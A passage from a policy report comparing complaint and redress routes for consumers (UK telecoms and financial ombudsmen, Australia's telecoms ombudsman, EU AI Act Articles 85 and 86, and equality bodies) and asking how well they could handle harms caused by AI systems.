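| Average award for distress and inconvenience | £107 | £183 |

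Lucerna concluded that both schemes were accessible, including to vulnerable people, and that most decisions were fair and clearly explained. It had some or significant concerns about accessibility in only one case from each scheme. It had such concerns about fairness in 11 cases at the Communications Ombudsman and four at CISAS. In eight of the 11 Ombudsman cases, the reviewers thought the award for distress was too low.

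Two of Lucerna's examples show the gap. The Communications Ombudsman awarded £30, on top of the £70 his provider had already paid, to a vulnerable man who depended on online services and could not receive one-time passcodes on his phone for months. CISAS awarded £500 to an 85-year-old woman whose provider had left her without phone or broadband for months. Lucerna considered the impact on both customers severe, but it saw awards of around £80 in routine cases, such as customers who could not get a voucher promised with a new phone.

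The two samples were not matched, so different kinds of complaint may explain part of the difference in average awards. The Communications Ombudsman may also order the provider to honour an earlier offer even if the complaint fails, whereas CISAS may award less than the provider had offered. Still, Lucerna thought it very likely that the Communications Ombudsman routinely awards less for distress, which gives a company with many complaints a reason to choose that scheme. The Ombudsman Association, a membership body for ombudsmen, had argued for a single scheme, but Ofcom kept both because it saw no major inconsistency in their decisions.

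### How many customers reach a scheme

Only 13% of the customers whom the six providers referred to a scheme went on to use it. The share ranged from about 4% at one provider to about 19% at another. Ofcom has no evidence on why the rest did not. Some may have settled with the provider after the referral, and others may have been worn out by then.

Many customers may not receive the referral. In 2023, 60% of the people who used the Communications Ombudsman had heard about it from their provider, as the rules require, down from 85% the year before. Among Virgin Media customers, the figure was 19%. These percentages leave out everyone who never found the scheme, so the true rate of referral may be lower. Ofcom also identified 58 companies that seemed to be breaking the membership rule, after customers reported that they had tried to complain and found no scheme to go to. It proposed to talk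 to the companies and consider enforcement where appropriate.

Ofcom's figures imply that the six providers received roughly 13 million complaints in two years, while the schemes accept about 38,000 cases a year, so well under 1% of complaints reach a scheme. The low share is not in itself a sign of failure, because providers resolve most complaints within days. It is more telling that hundreds of thousands of customers still have a complaint open when the waiting period ends, and most of them never use the schemes, which are free.

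### Australia's ombudsman and regulator

Australia has a single scheme, the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman. Customers escalated 6.6% of complaints to it in 2024/25, up from 6.1% the year before, according to *More telco customers turning to Ombudsman for complaint resolution* (2025) from the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA). An ACMA member said the industry was leaving too much of the work to the ombudsman. The share rose again, to 6.9%, in 2025/26, according to Telecompaper's *Telco complaints fall 10.8% but TIO referrals remain elevated*.

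The share of complaints escalated to the ombudsman rose because complaints to providers fell, not because more people went to the ombudsman. In 2024/25 complaints to providers fell by 6.8%, to 838,767, while the number escalated stayed at about 55,000. In 2025/26 both fell, but complaints fell faster. Most of the decline was in complaints that providers settled themselves, perhaps because they had fixed some of the easy problems.

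The Australian share is also much higher than the British one, partly because it includes people whom the ombudsman sends back to their provider for another try. The Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025-26* gives 53,834 complaints for the year and 14,953 people who returned after that referral. Those who returned amount to about 2% of complaints to providers. The totals do not show how many of the others had their problem solved and how many gave up.

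The first independent review of the scheme required by Australian law, published in about 2017, covered this gap, among other subjects. Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Independent Review of Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman* summarises its findings. The reviewers said the scheme had high awareness, credibility and support among most groups, and recommended that it check what happened to customers it had sent back. They reported that the industry was pressing the ombudsman to cut work that companies regarded as outside its core role, such as policy and consumer engagement. The reviewers wanted more of this work, including a significant expansion of investigations into systemic problems, which are faults that affect many customers. They also urged the ombudsman to refer unresolved systemic problems to the regulator more readily. The ombudsman supported all the recommendations, some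 only in principle.

ACMA enforces the industry's rules and acts when a company defies the ombudsman. In late 2025 it ordered a provider called Best Telecom to refund a customer and improve its complaint handling after the company failed to comply with the scheme, according to ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026). An Optus outage in September 2025 shows why both bodies are needed. It lasted almost 14 hours and stopped hundreds of emergency calls. Complaints to the ombudsman about emergency access surged, but awards to individual customers could not make the network safer. ACMA ordered Optus to hand over information on its outage procedures and how it tests system changes.

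Under this arrangement a company can settle each complaint without changing the practice that caused it. AFDJ's *Financial hardship support from telcos missing the mark for rural customers* reports that the ombudsman reviewed more than 900 complaints from customers in financial hardship, made in the first full year of a new industry standard on hardship, and found that companies were still failing to support these customers consistently. ACCAN, the national consumer body for communications, points to a 46% rise in hardship complaints in 2024/25 in *Ombudsman report rings alarm bells on consumer harm* (2025) and says the figures "once again" show a pattern of harmful conduct.

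Much of ACMA's response tells companies how to comply in future and does not itself punish them for the past. ACMA reports that in the third quarter of 2025 it was monitoring four court-enforceable undertakings and one remedial direction, and found no breaches of them. The reliance on such measures partly supports the criticism that systemic faults go unpunished, but ACMA can also seek financial penalties. The rise in hardship complaints may also overstate any rise in misconduct, since more customers could have learned from the new standard that they had grounds to complain.

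### Which conditions AI harms meet

These schemes depend on phone companies being required to join, and a regulator can act if a company ignores a decision. They offer no remedy against companies that are not members. InDaily Queensland's *Mobile complaints surge over callers being cut off from emergency services* (2026) reports that Australians were increasingly complaining to the telecoms ombudsman about social networks, which it was not equipped to deal with. People with a complaint against an AI developer would face the same obstacle. But they can use a scheme if the company using the AI already belongs to it. If a phone company's chatbot quotes the wrong price, for example, the customer can bring an ordinary complaint about mis-selling or customer service, and the ombudsman need not understand how the chatbot works.

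The customer in such a case also knows which company to blame and where to complain, because the bill gives the provider's name and the scheme's contact details. Job applicants rejected by software may not know that software was involved. The schemes can also turn away complainants who are not the company's customers. The applicants would fail that test because they are not customers of either the employer or the developer, and so would Angela Lipps, who had no dealings with the maker of the software that matched her face. Complaints that involve more than one provider are difficult even in telecoms, and the Australian reviewers recommended new powers to deal with them. AI complaints would often involve both a developer and a deployer.

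Phone disputes are also small and similar to one another. An overcharge has a definite amount, the tariff shows what the customer should have paid, and a caseworker who has seen hundreds of similar cases can decide in weeks. Disputes over a chatbot's wrong information about a fare or refund are similar. A refused loan fits less well, because the loss depends on what a correct decision would have been, and such disputes belong with the financial ombudsman. Six months in jail or a teenager's self-harm does not fit at all, and distress payments that average between £100 and £200 give little guidance on how much compensation such harms deserve.

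Even a small AI dispute can depend on evidence that these schemes are poorly placed to test. In one of Lucerna's cases, a customer insisted that he had never ordered an extra service and that the provider's system must have added it by mistake. The scheme found it more likely that the customer had made the change. Lucerna thought this was reasonable and that further investigation would probably achieve little, but noted that such a customer may find it extremely difficult to prove his case. Someone who disputes what an AI system did would often have the same difficulty, and the caseworker would need the system's records and someone able to interpret them.

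The exclusions would rule out other AI cases. CISAS does not consider whether a company's general commercial decisions are fair, and its adjudicators apply this exclusion broadly. One customer who was struggling with her bills paid an instalment a day late, and the company refused her another payment plan and began debt collection. The adjudicator ruled that the refusal was a commercial decision on which they could not comment. A company could also describe the thresholds in an automated credit check as a commercial decision. If a customer argued instead that the check used inaccurate personal data, the scheme would send that data protection complaint to the ICO.

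## The financial ombudsman

The Financial Ombudsman Service handles complaints from customers of UK banks, insurers and lenders, much as the two telecoms schemes do for phone customers, but it deals with far more cases and far larger sums. Parliament created it under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 as a quick, informal alternative to the courts. It received about 215,000 new cases from consumers and small businesses in 2025/26. It covers several kinds of decision that firms now hand to software, such as whether to grant a loan, pay an insurance claim or block an account.

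### How it decides

The customer must first complain to the firm, which normally has eight weeks to answer. A customer who is unhappy with the answer, or has not had one by then, can go to the ombudsman, usually within six months of the firm's final response. The complaint must also be made within six years of the event or, if later, within three years of when the customer knew, or should have known, that they had cause to complain. The three-year alternative could help people harmed by an AI system, who may find out long afterwards that anything went wrong.

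An investigator at the service collects evidence from both sides and proposes an outcome. If either side rejects it, an ombudsman reviews the case and makes a final decision. As in the telecoms schemes, the decision binds the firm only if the customer accepts it. The firm cannot appeal, but it can ask the High Court to rule that the decision was unlawful.

The 2000 Act requires the ombudsman to decide by what is, in his or her opinion, "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". The ombudsman considers the law, the regulator's rules and guidance, industry codes and good industry practice at the time. The ombudsman can depart from the strict legal position but has to explain why.

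The award limits rise with inflation each April, and the Financial Ombudsman Service has announced the 2026 increase. The other figures below come from its *Our 2026/27 Plans and Budget* (2026).

| Term | From April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Highest award, for events since 1 April 2019 | £455,000 |
| Highest award, for earlier events | £205,000 |
| Firm's fee for each case | £680, after a free allowance worth £2,000 |
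| If a paid representative brings the case and the firm wins | The firm pays £500 and the representative £260 |
| If a paid representative brings the case and the consumer wins | The firm pays £680 and the representative £80 |
| Levy on all firms together | £86 million a year |

A firm pays the full £680 even if it wins against a customer who had no paid representative, so settling a £300 complaint can be cheaper than defending it.

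### Speed, cost and confidence

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | 305,726 | 214,600 |
| Cases resolved | 227,253 | 224,000 |
| Uphold rate | 34% | 30% |
| Resolved within three months | 42% | 46% |
| Share of new cases from paid representatives | About 50% | 18% |
| Cost per case | £1,029 | £1,175 |
| Customers with confidence in the service | 58% | 59% |
| Public awareness of the service | 52% | 54% |

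The case numbers and uphold rates come from the Financial Ombudsman Service's release for 2024/25 and, for 2025/26, its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. Most of the other figures are in its *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). The three-month figures leave out motor finance cases, most of which the service could not decide.

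It is less clear whether the service also resolved a larger share of cases within six months. The figure for 2025/26 was 77%, but the annual report gives the previous year's as 72% in its summary and 83% in its performance table. A fall seems more likely, because the text beside the table attributes pressure on this measure to fewer easy cases and more customers asking for an ombudsman.

The service had 157,990 open cases at the end of March 2026. It could make no progress on about 93,000 of them, mostly about motor finance, because of unresolved legal and regulatory questions. It had reduced the number of other open cases by 16% in a year.

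The cost per case rose by 14%, mainly because the service resolved 46,000 fewer cases than it had budgeted for. Part of the increase came from better complaints, which people abandon less often. Abandoned cases are cheap to close, so having fewer of them raises the average cost.

The 59% confidence figure comes from a survey of people who complained without a paid representative. The annual report notes that the result of a case often influences a person's view of the process, so 59% is respectable when the uphold rate is 30%. If the people surveyed won as often as complainants in general, about two in five of those who lost must have had confidence in the service, even if every winner did.

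Research helps explain how a body that rejects most complaints can keep people's trust. Creutzfeldt and Bradford (2016), in *Dispute Resolution Outside of Courts*, surveyed recent users of UK ombudsmen and found that people who thought the procedure fair were more willing to accept the decision. Gilad (2008), in *Accountability or Expectations Management?*, studied the Financial Ombudsman Service and found that its staff, besides holding firms to account, brought complainants' expectations closer to what staff thought a firm could reasonably be asked to do. Someone who accepts a rejection may therefore have received a good explanation or may have learned to expect less. Satisfaction surveys cannot distinguish between the two, and the difference would matter most where the complainant cannot check the explanation, as with a decision made by software.

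### Why the uphold rate moves

In 2024/25 the service upheld about 37% of the complaints that consumers brought themselves and about 27% of those brought by paid representatives. With those figures, the overall rate would have been 32% if representatives had brought half of the decided cases and 36% if they had brought a tenth. The overall rate can therefore change by four points without any change in how the service judges complaints.

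The rate fell to 30% in 2025/26, although on that reasoning it should have risen, because representatives brought far fewer cases. Motor finance probably explains much of the fall. The service could not decide most motor finance complaints, but it could close those that clearly had no basis, such as complaints about loans on which the dealer had earned little or no commission, and these all counted as not upheld. In April to June 2026 the overall rate was 26%, but 30% without motor finance, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026).

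Even 30% is well below the 37% for consumers' own complaints in 2024/25, although paid representatives brought only 3% of cases in that quarter. The uphold rate may have fallen partly because, under newer rules, banks reimburse more victims of payment scams without the service's involvement, and the disputes that still reach it may be weaker on average.

### Motor finance

Car finance showed how the service copes when one practice affects millions of people. Lenders paid commission to car dealers who arranged loans. Under some arrangements, the dealer set the interest rate and earned more by setting it higher, and many borrowers did not know this.

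In January 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, paused the handling of some motor finance complaints while it investigated. Motor finance cases at the ombudsman still rose from 12,604 in 2023/24 to 73,328 in 2024/25, partly because of a Court of Appeal ruling in October 2024 that strongly favoured borrowers.

The Supreme Court ruled on the same three borrowers' cases, *Hopcraft*, *Wrench* and *Johnson*, on 1 August 2025. It rejected the broadest claims, holding that the dealers had no duty to put the borrowers' interests first. But it found that the lender's relationship with one borrower, Marcus Johnson, was unfair under consumer credit law, partly because the undisclosed commission was 55% of the total charge for credit. The FCA then consulted on a compensation scheme and received more than 1,000 responses, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Motor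 finance compensation scheme to include implementation period* (2026).

The final scheme, published in March 2026, covers 12.1 million loan agreements made between 2007 and 2024. The FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. Lenders check their records for three features that a borrower should have been told about clearly: a dealer's power to set the interest rate for more commission, a high commission, or a tie between dealer and lender.
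2. They tell people who have complained whether they are owed money. They also contact people who have not complained but are probably owed something.
3. For most people, compensation is the average of two amounts: the commission, and an estimate of the extra interest they paid. The estimate assumes that a fair rate would have been 17% lower, or 21% lower for loans before April 2014.
4. Lenders add interest, and a cap reduces the payment in about one case in three.
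5. A borrower who thinks that the lender has misapplied the rules can go to the ombudsman, which can enforce the scheme but cannot substitute its own view of what is fair.

The average payment would be about £830. The FCA expects 75% of eligible people to claim, for a total of £7.5 billion. It estimates that handling the same complaints through the ombudsman or the courts would cost lenders over £6 billion more. The 75% is a forecast, but it is far above the 13% of phone customers who used a dispute scheme after their provider referred them. Lenders have to look for the victims, and borrowers don't need to have noticed the harm or be able to prove it.

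No lender has yet had to pay anything under the FCA's motor finance redress scheme. Volkswagen Financial Services, Mercedes Benz Financial Services and Crédit Agricole Auto Finance challenged it in the Upper Tribunal. The consumer organisation Consumer Voice also challenged it, for opposite reasons. It argues that the scheme could leave people several hundred pounds short per claim, according to Financial Reporter's *Compensation under FCA's redress scheme could be 'delayed until 2028 or beyond'*. In July 2026 the tribunal suspended the duty to calculate and pay compensation. The hearing will now run from 16 February to 3 March 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*).

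A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Final Policy Introducing A Motor Finance Redress Scheme* explains that the FCA split the scheme into two, for loans before and after April 2014, so that a legal challenge would be less likely to delay payments on the newer loans. Those payments have still been delayed.

If the scheme survives without an appeal, the FCA expects payments to begin in 2027, about three years after the pause. If it does not survive, the FCA may consult on a new one, which could take until 2028 or beyond, or it may tell lenders to answer each complaint within eight weeks, with the ombudsman deciding the disputes that remain. The FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended* (2026) says the ombudsman is preparing for a significant rise in cases if lenders are told to do this. The episode shows the limits of individual complaints, which overwhelmed the ombudsman before the law was settled,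 and of a collective scheme, which was worth billions and gave both lenders and consumer groups a reason to go to court.

### Charging paid representatives

Claims management companies and law firms bring complaints for consumers in return for a share of any award, which can exceed 30%. They brought about a quarter of cases in 2023/24 and about half in 2024/25. Complainants withdrew or abandoned many of these cases. In 2024/25 they did so in almost half of the 71,682 complaints about irresponsible or unaffordable lending, most of which came from representatives.

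From April 2025, representatives had to pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, according to City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul* (2026). Their share of cases fell to 18% in 2025/26 and 3% in April to June 2026. The proportion of complaints that people withdrew or abandoned fell from 35% to 18%. The free allowance is now £2,000 worth of fees, enough for seven losing cases or 25 winning ones.

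The charge doesn't explain the whole fall in new cases. Motor finance complaints dropped by about 49,000 in 2025/26, largely because the FCA had announced it was planning a scheme. Lending complaints dropped by about 47,000, most likely because of the charge. All other complaints together rose by about 3%, so the charge does not seem to have put people off complaining in general.

It probably stopped some good claims as well as many bad ones. Even complaints brought by representatives succeeded 27% of the time in 2024/25, and the published figures do not show how many people who would have used a representative complained by themselves instead. Those who did are better off, because they keep the whole award. The service recorded 25% of its complainants as vulnerable in 2025/26, up from 10%, but it had also trained its staff to identify vulnerability, so the rise does not show that more vulnerable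 people are reaching it.

### The dispute over "fair and reasonable"

Because the test depends on the ombudsman's opinion, a firm can follow the regulator's rules and still lose. Firms object that they cannot predict what the service will require. They also argue that applying the same reasoning to thousands of similar complaints amounts to making rules, which is the FCA's job. UK Finance's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2025) called changes to the test "central to restoring consistency" and warned that delay would increase the cost of redress. UK Finance represents banks, which would benefit from the change, but the point about predictability has some merit because firms cannot appeal.

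The government broadly agreed with the firms. HM Treasury's *Financial Ombudsman Service reform to deliver fast and impartial complaint resolution* (2026) says that the service had acted as a "quasi-regulator" in a small but significant minority of cases. The ministry's detailed plans are in HM Treasury's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026), which responds to 601 submissions:

- If a firm has met its obligations under the relevant FCA rules, the service must find that it acted fairly and reasonably on that part of the complaint.
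- The service must ask the FCA for its view if a rule is ambiguous or if an issue could affect many consumers or firms.
- Nobody can bring a complaint more than ten years after the event, unless the FCA makes an exception.
- The Chief Ombudsman takes overall responsibility for all decisions, to make them more consistent.

Some consumer groups doubted that the existing test caused enough trouble to justify changing it. They thought its flexibility lets an ombudsman treat people fairly when the rules did not anticipate their circumstances. They and others feared that decisions would be slower because staff would have to interpret a large rulebook, and thought that firms would benefit more than consumers from the referral system because they know the rules better. The Treasury replied that the ombudsman would still examine all the circumstances to establish whether the firm had met its obligations.

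How much would change depends largely on the Consumer Duty, a broad FCA rule requiring firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If an ombudsman can still find against a firm for breaching the Duty, ombudsmen will decide much the same question as they do now. But the government also plans to take a power to leave particular rules out of the new test or treat them differently, and it mentions the Duty when describing this power. If the power were used on the Duty, firms that had followed the detailed rules could win more often. Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, lists the unresolved position of the Duty and the lack of a formal appeal as the main remaining gaps for firms.

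The ten-year limit could also matter a great deal. The motor finance scheme covers loans from as far back as 2007, and without an exception, the limit would prevent the ombudsman from considering complaints about loans that old.

In Australia, firms have also complained of uncertainty, because the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which replaced three bodies in 2018, decides complaints by what is "fair in all the circumstances". An independent review for the Australian Treasury in 2021 found that AFCA was generally performing well. It recommended that AFCA focus on four things when judging fairness: legal principles, industry codes, good industry practice and its own previous decisions. This is a milder response than the British one, because it guides the decision-maker's judgment without making compliance with the rules a complete defence.

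Parliament has not yet enacted the British reforms. The Financial Services and Markets Bill had passed the House of Lords but was still in the House of Commons on 27 November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026). The legal test in the 2000 Act therefore still applies.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) describes smaller changes the service has made under its existing powers. Since 1 October 2026 its rules have been explicit that it judges firms by the standards in force at the time of the events. Consumer groups opposed its proposal to stop considering "good industry practice", which it continues to consider while Parliament debates the bill. The service also has wider grounds for dismissing a complaint without deciding it, for example if another regulator or complaints scheme is already dealing with the matter.

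The service dismissed only about 1,000 of the 225,000 complaints it closed in 2024/25, so few people have met this obstacle. A planned registration stage could affect more people. Staff would check that a complaint was ready to investigate before accepting it, because cases with missing information take over three weeks longer to reach a first assessment. But around a quarter of people in a YouGov survey said that being asked for information earlier could make them less likely to pursue a complaint. The service began testing the approach on fraud cases in October 2026 and has postponed the formal rules.

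### What it can do about AI

If a bank's software refuses a loan or blocks an account, the customer can complain to the ombudsman through the ordinary procedure. The complaint is against the bank, whoever built the software, so the customer doesn't have to settle whether the bank or the developer is responsible. The bank has to cooperate with the ombudsman, so an investigator can ask for records that the customer would struggle to obtain alone. The ombudsman could order the bank to correct an error, reconsider the application or pay compensation. It is unlikely to order a bank to lend, because lenders can decide, within the law, whom to lend to.

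The proposed test could make these cases harder to win. If an automated credit check complied with the relevant FCA rules, the ombudsman would have to find that the bank had acted fairly on that point, even if the result made little sense for that customer.

Harris (2026), the ombudsman service's chief operating officer, writes in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* that people who take advice from unregulated AI platforms are unlikely to be able to rely on the ombudsman if the advice proves wrong. If a pension provider's chatbot and a general-purpose chatbot gave two people the same wrong answer about a pension, only the person who used the provider's chatbot could complain to the ombudsman. Citizens Advice, a UK advice charity, has reported a rise in complaints from people who sought financial advice from AI.

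Governments have extended the ombudsman's remit to new products before. The ombudsman has covered buy now, pay later loans since July 2026, and the FCA has proposed adding regulated cryptoasset services when the new rules for those services take effect in October 2027. Both extensions follow from bringing the sellers under financial regulation, which does not cover most chatbot developers.

Harris says complaints about firms' own use of AI remain low. This may mean the systems cause little harm, or that customers do not know when AI was involved. He also warns that automated complaint-sorting systems could filter out complex cases or miss signs of vulnerability. Since every complaint must start with the firm, a fault in its sorting system could stop people before they learn an ombudsman exists.

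In a small sample of cases, up to a third of replies to the ombudsman service's initial assessments appeared to be written wholly or largely by AI. Harris says AI helps people who have difficulty with writing or English, but some submissions include invented laws and past decisions that staff must check. Some paid representatives have sent more than 200 pages in reply to a six-page provisional decision.

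Other harms are outside the service's remit even when a financial firm caused them. It can compensate people for distress and inconvenience but not for the pain and suffering of a personal injury, so it could offer little to someone whom a bank's chatbot had encouraged to self-harm. It can also dismiss a bank employee's complaint about an employment matter.

A faulty credit model used on a million applicants would cause mass harm, as in motor finance, and individual complaints would probably work no better. The FCA could order a compensation scheme, but it would be harder to design than one for motor finance. Car lenders can look up the commission on each loan and put it into a formula. A lender with a faulty model would have to rerun old applications to find out whom it had wrongly refused, and its records would not show what each of them had lost by going without the loan.

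## Complaint bodies for AI: existing powers and proposals

The complaint bodies described so far deal with an AI system only as part of something else, such as a bank's service or a company's handling of personal data. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose, lets people complain about the system itself. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that a company or agency has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks whether products on the EU market follow the rules. Under Article 86, people affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation. Neither article gives a right to compensation or a new decision.

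### What an Article 85 complaint can achieve

A complainant need not be the company's customer, or even a victim. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists affected individuals, consumers, companies and public interest organisations among those who can use the EU-level version of the procedure. A telecoms or financial scheme would exclude someone like Angela Lipps because she was not a customer, but that obstacle does not apply here.

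Under the current text of the AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. The provision sets no deadline and does not require the authority to decide the complaint or report the result. People who complain under the GDPR have firmer rights, since they can go to court if the data protection authority has not told them about progress within three months.

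The authority has much more power over the AI system. If it has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must order the company to fix it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, within 15 working days at most. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban the system from the national market. It can also demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still poses a risk. A victim who mainly wants a dangerous system stopped could therefore get more from this route than from the ICO. However, the route provides no compensation, and fines imposed by the Commission's AI Office go to the EU budget.

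*Regulating AI Agents* observes that people cannot sue for breaches of the AI Act, though they can sue under other EU laws. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) likewise finds no redress mechanism for individuals and suggests that developers create their own, with a named officer to oversee complaints. Lawmakers left redress out on purpose. According to recital 170, EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI. The long wait in noyb's two complaints against OpenAI is one reason to doubt that.

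### Finding the right authority

The AI Office alone is responsible for two kinds of system. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer or a company in the same group, which would include ChatGPT. The second is systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines, such as Facebook, YouTube and Google Search. National authorities deal with the rest. If a school used ChatGPT to mark essays unfairly, a complaint about the school would go to a national authority and a complaint about OpenAI would go to the AI Office.

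The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* is an online form for complaints to the AI Office. Complainants must give their name and contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the suspected breach. They receive a reference number, and the AI Office tells them if the complaint falls outside its remit. It may pass the complaint to a national authority if the complainant agrees. The form excludes breaches of other EU laws and of national law, so complainants need to know whether their grievance concerns the AI Act or, for example, the GDPR. It also excludes breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. Only companies that build products on those models have a separate channel for complaints about these breaches.

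The instructions do not fully explain which authority handles which systems. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the form lists fewer exceptions than the Act, which also leaves systems provided by banks, police forces and border authorities to national authorities.

The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and order companies to give it access to their systems, and it can start using these powers on the basis of a complaint alone. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, if a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office must say within four months whether it will. This deadline does not apply to complaints from the public.

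National arrangements vary widely. artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, reports that Cyprus gave the whole job to its Commissioner of Communications, while Finland divided it among several authorities. Ireland named about 15, according to Euronews (2025). The law firm CMS warns of fragmentation in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. Each country must also name a single point of contact, but this is mainly a liaison office. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*, the German one publishes the authorities' contact details and deals with EU institutions and other countries. A German complainant can at least look up the right authority there.

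EU countries had to choose their AI Act authorities by August 2025. A year later, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had given the Commission final notice of their contact points, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had sent notices that awaited a final national decision. In much of the EU, the office that would receive a complaint may not be set up yet.

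### What people can complain about, and when

Article 85 has applied since August 2026, but a complaint has to concern a rule that is already in force. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that matter most to people who have lost a job, a loan or a benefit.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act, including Articles 85 and 86 and most of the duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
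| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, education, policing and access to essential services |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Rules for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Victims of sexual deepfakes have gained the most so far. The new ban covers tools intended to make such images. It also covers other AI systems if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use them to make such images and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. A complaint could get the tool taken off the market, but the victim would still have to ask websites to delete copies of the images.

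A job applicant who suspects that screening software is biased has to wait until December 2027 to complain that the developer broke the rules for high-risk systems. Even then, the rules will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after that date. Companies update software often, so the exemption may soon cover fewer systems, but it also gives companies a reason to leave faulty systems unchanged. The Act will do little for people in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's position, even after 2027, because it has no general rule that a chatbot's statements must be true.

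### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person affected by a decision that an organisation based on the output of a high-risk AI system can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

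Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills part of the gap in the GDPR, whose special protections apply only to decisions made solely by automated means. Suppose software ranks 200 applicants and a manager reads the top 20 applications. An applicant ranked 150th could use Article 86 to find out that no person had read hers, even though a manager made the final choice, and then use this in a discrimination claim. The article does not let her demand a fresh assessment, and it sets no deadline for the employer's answer.

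To ask for an explanation under Article 86, a person also needs to know that an AI system was used in the decision. From December 2027, organisations will have to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make a decision about them. This notice may matter more than the explanation itself.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 before then. The 2026 amendments did not change or postpone it, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. An employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, and an applicant could reply that the Act already lists hiring software as high-risk. Until a court decides, an organisation that refuses to explain takes only a small risk.

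### Equality bodies

Victims of discrimination can also turn to an equality body, a public body that promotes equal treatment and helps victims. EU countries must have one, but they may choose whether its decisions are binding. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, for example, issues non-binding rulings on individual complaints, which are free to file and do not require a lawyer. Once complainants present facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none. This rule helps people who cannot examine the AI system themselves.

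Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that the university's exam-monitoring software often failed to detect her face unless she shone a light on it. In December 2022 the institute found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, and gave the university ten weeks to disprove it. After the university produced data on her exam sessions, the institute concluded in October 2023 that the software had not put her at a disadvantage because of her race, although it criticised how the university had dealt with her complaint. Pocornie still got an answer based on records that she could not have obtained alone. The case also shows that shifting the burden of proof does not settle a dispute when one side holds all the data.

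In February 2025 the institute ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated on the basis of sex through Facebook's system for choosing who sees job adverts. The campaign group Global Witness had placed adverts without asking for a male or female audience, and Facebook had shown those for typically female jobs mainly to women. Global Witness brought the complaint with the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann. No individual could easily have brought this case, because people do not know which adverts they have not seen. The ruling did not oblige Meta to change its system or compensate anyone, and a woman who wanted damages would still have to go to court.

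A company can also ask for a ruling on its own conduct, but this relies on the company wanting to know the answer. The Dutch dating app Breeze asked for one because it suspected that its algorithm gave people with darker skin or a non-Dutch background a lower chance of a match. In 2023 the institute told Breeze that it could, and must, adjust the algorithm.

Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission does not decide individual complaints, though it can support people who go to a court or tribunal. In the EU, Article 77 of the AI Act lets equality bodies request documents about an AI system from the market surveillance authority, which must ask the developer or deployer for them if necessary. If the documents do not show whether a high-risk system has breached people's rights, the equality body can ask the authority to test the system. Individual complainants have no such powers, so a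 discrimination complaint may be worth making to an equality body even where its decision is not binding.

### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommended that the UK government explore the value of an "AI ombudsman" to support people affected by AI and show regulators what harm was occurring. Ifejesu Ogunleye's *AI's Redress Problem* (2022), a paper for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, had already argued for better redress for consumers harmed by AI.

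The evidence in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) comes mainly from AWO, a law firm that assessed the protection available in three invented cases. In one, an employer used AI to manage shifts. AWO judged it impractical for workers to enforce their rights, because a data protection claim meant suing and the Employment Tribunal would hear only some of the complaints. In another, a lender used biometric data to assess a mortgage application. AWO thought redress was practical there, because the applicant could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge, but that the harm would be very hard to discover and prove. An ombudsman would therefore mainly help people who already suspect that something went wrong.

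These were legal opinions on hypothetical cases and assumed that Parliament would pass a data protection bill that it later dropped. In a public survey by the institute, 59% of people said that clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision would make them more comfortable with AI. This shows support for a right of appeal, which an employer or a bank could provide itself, but not necessarily for a new complaint body.

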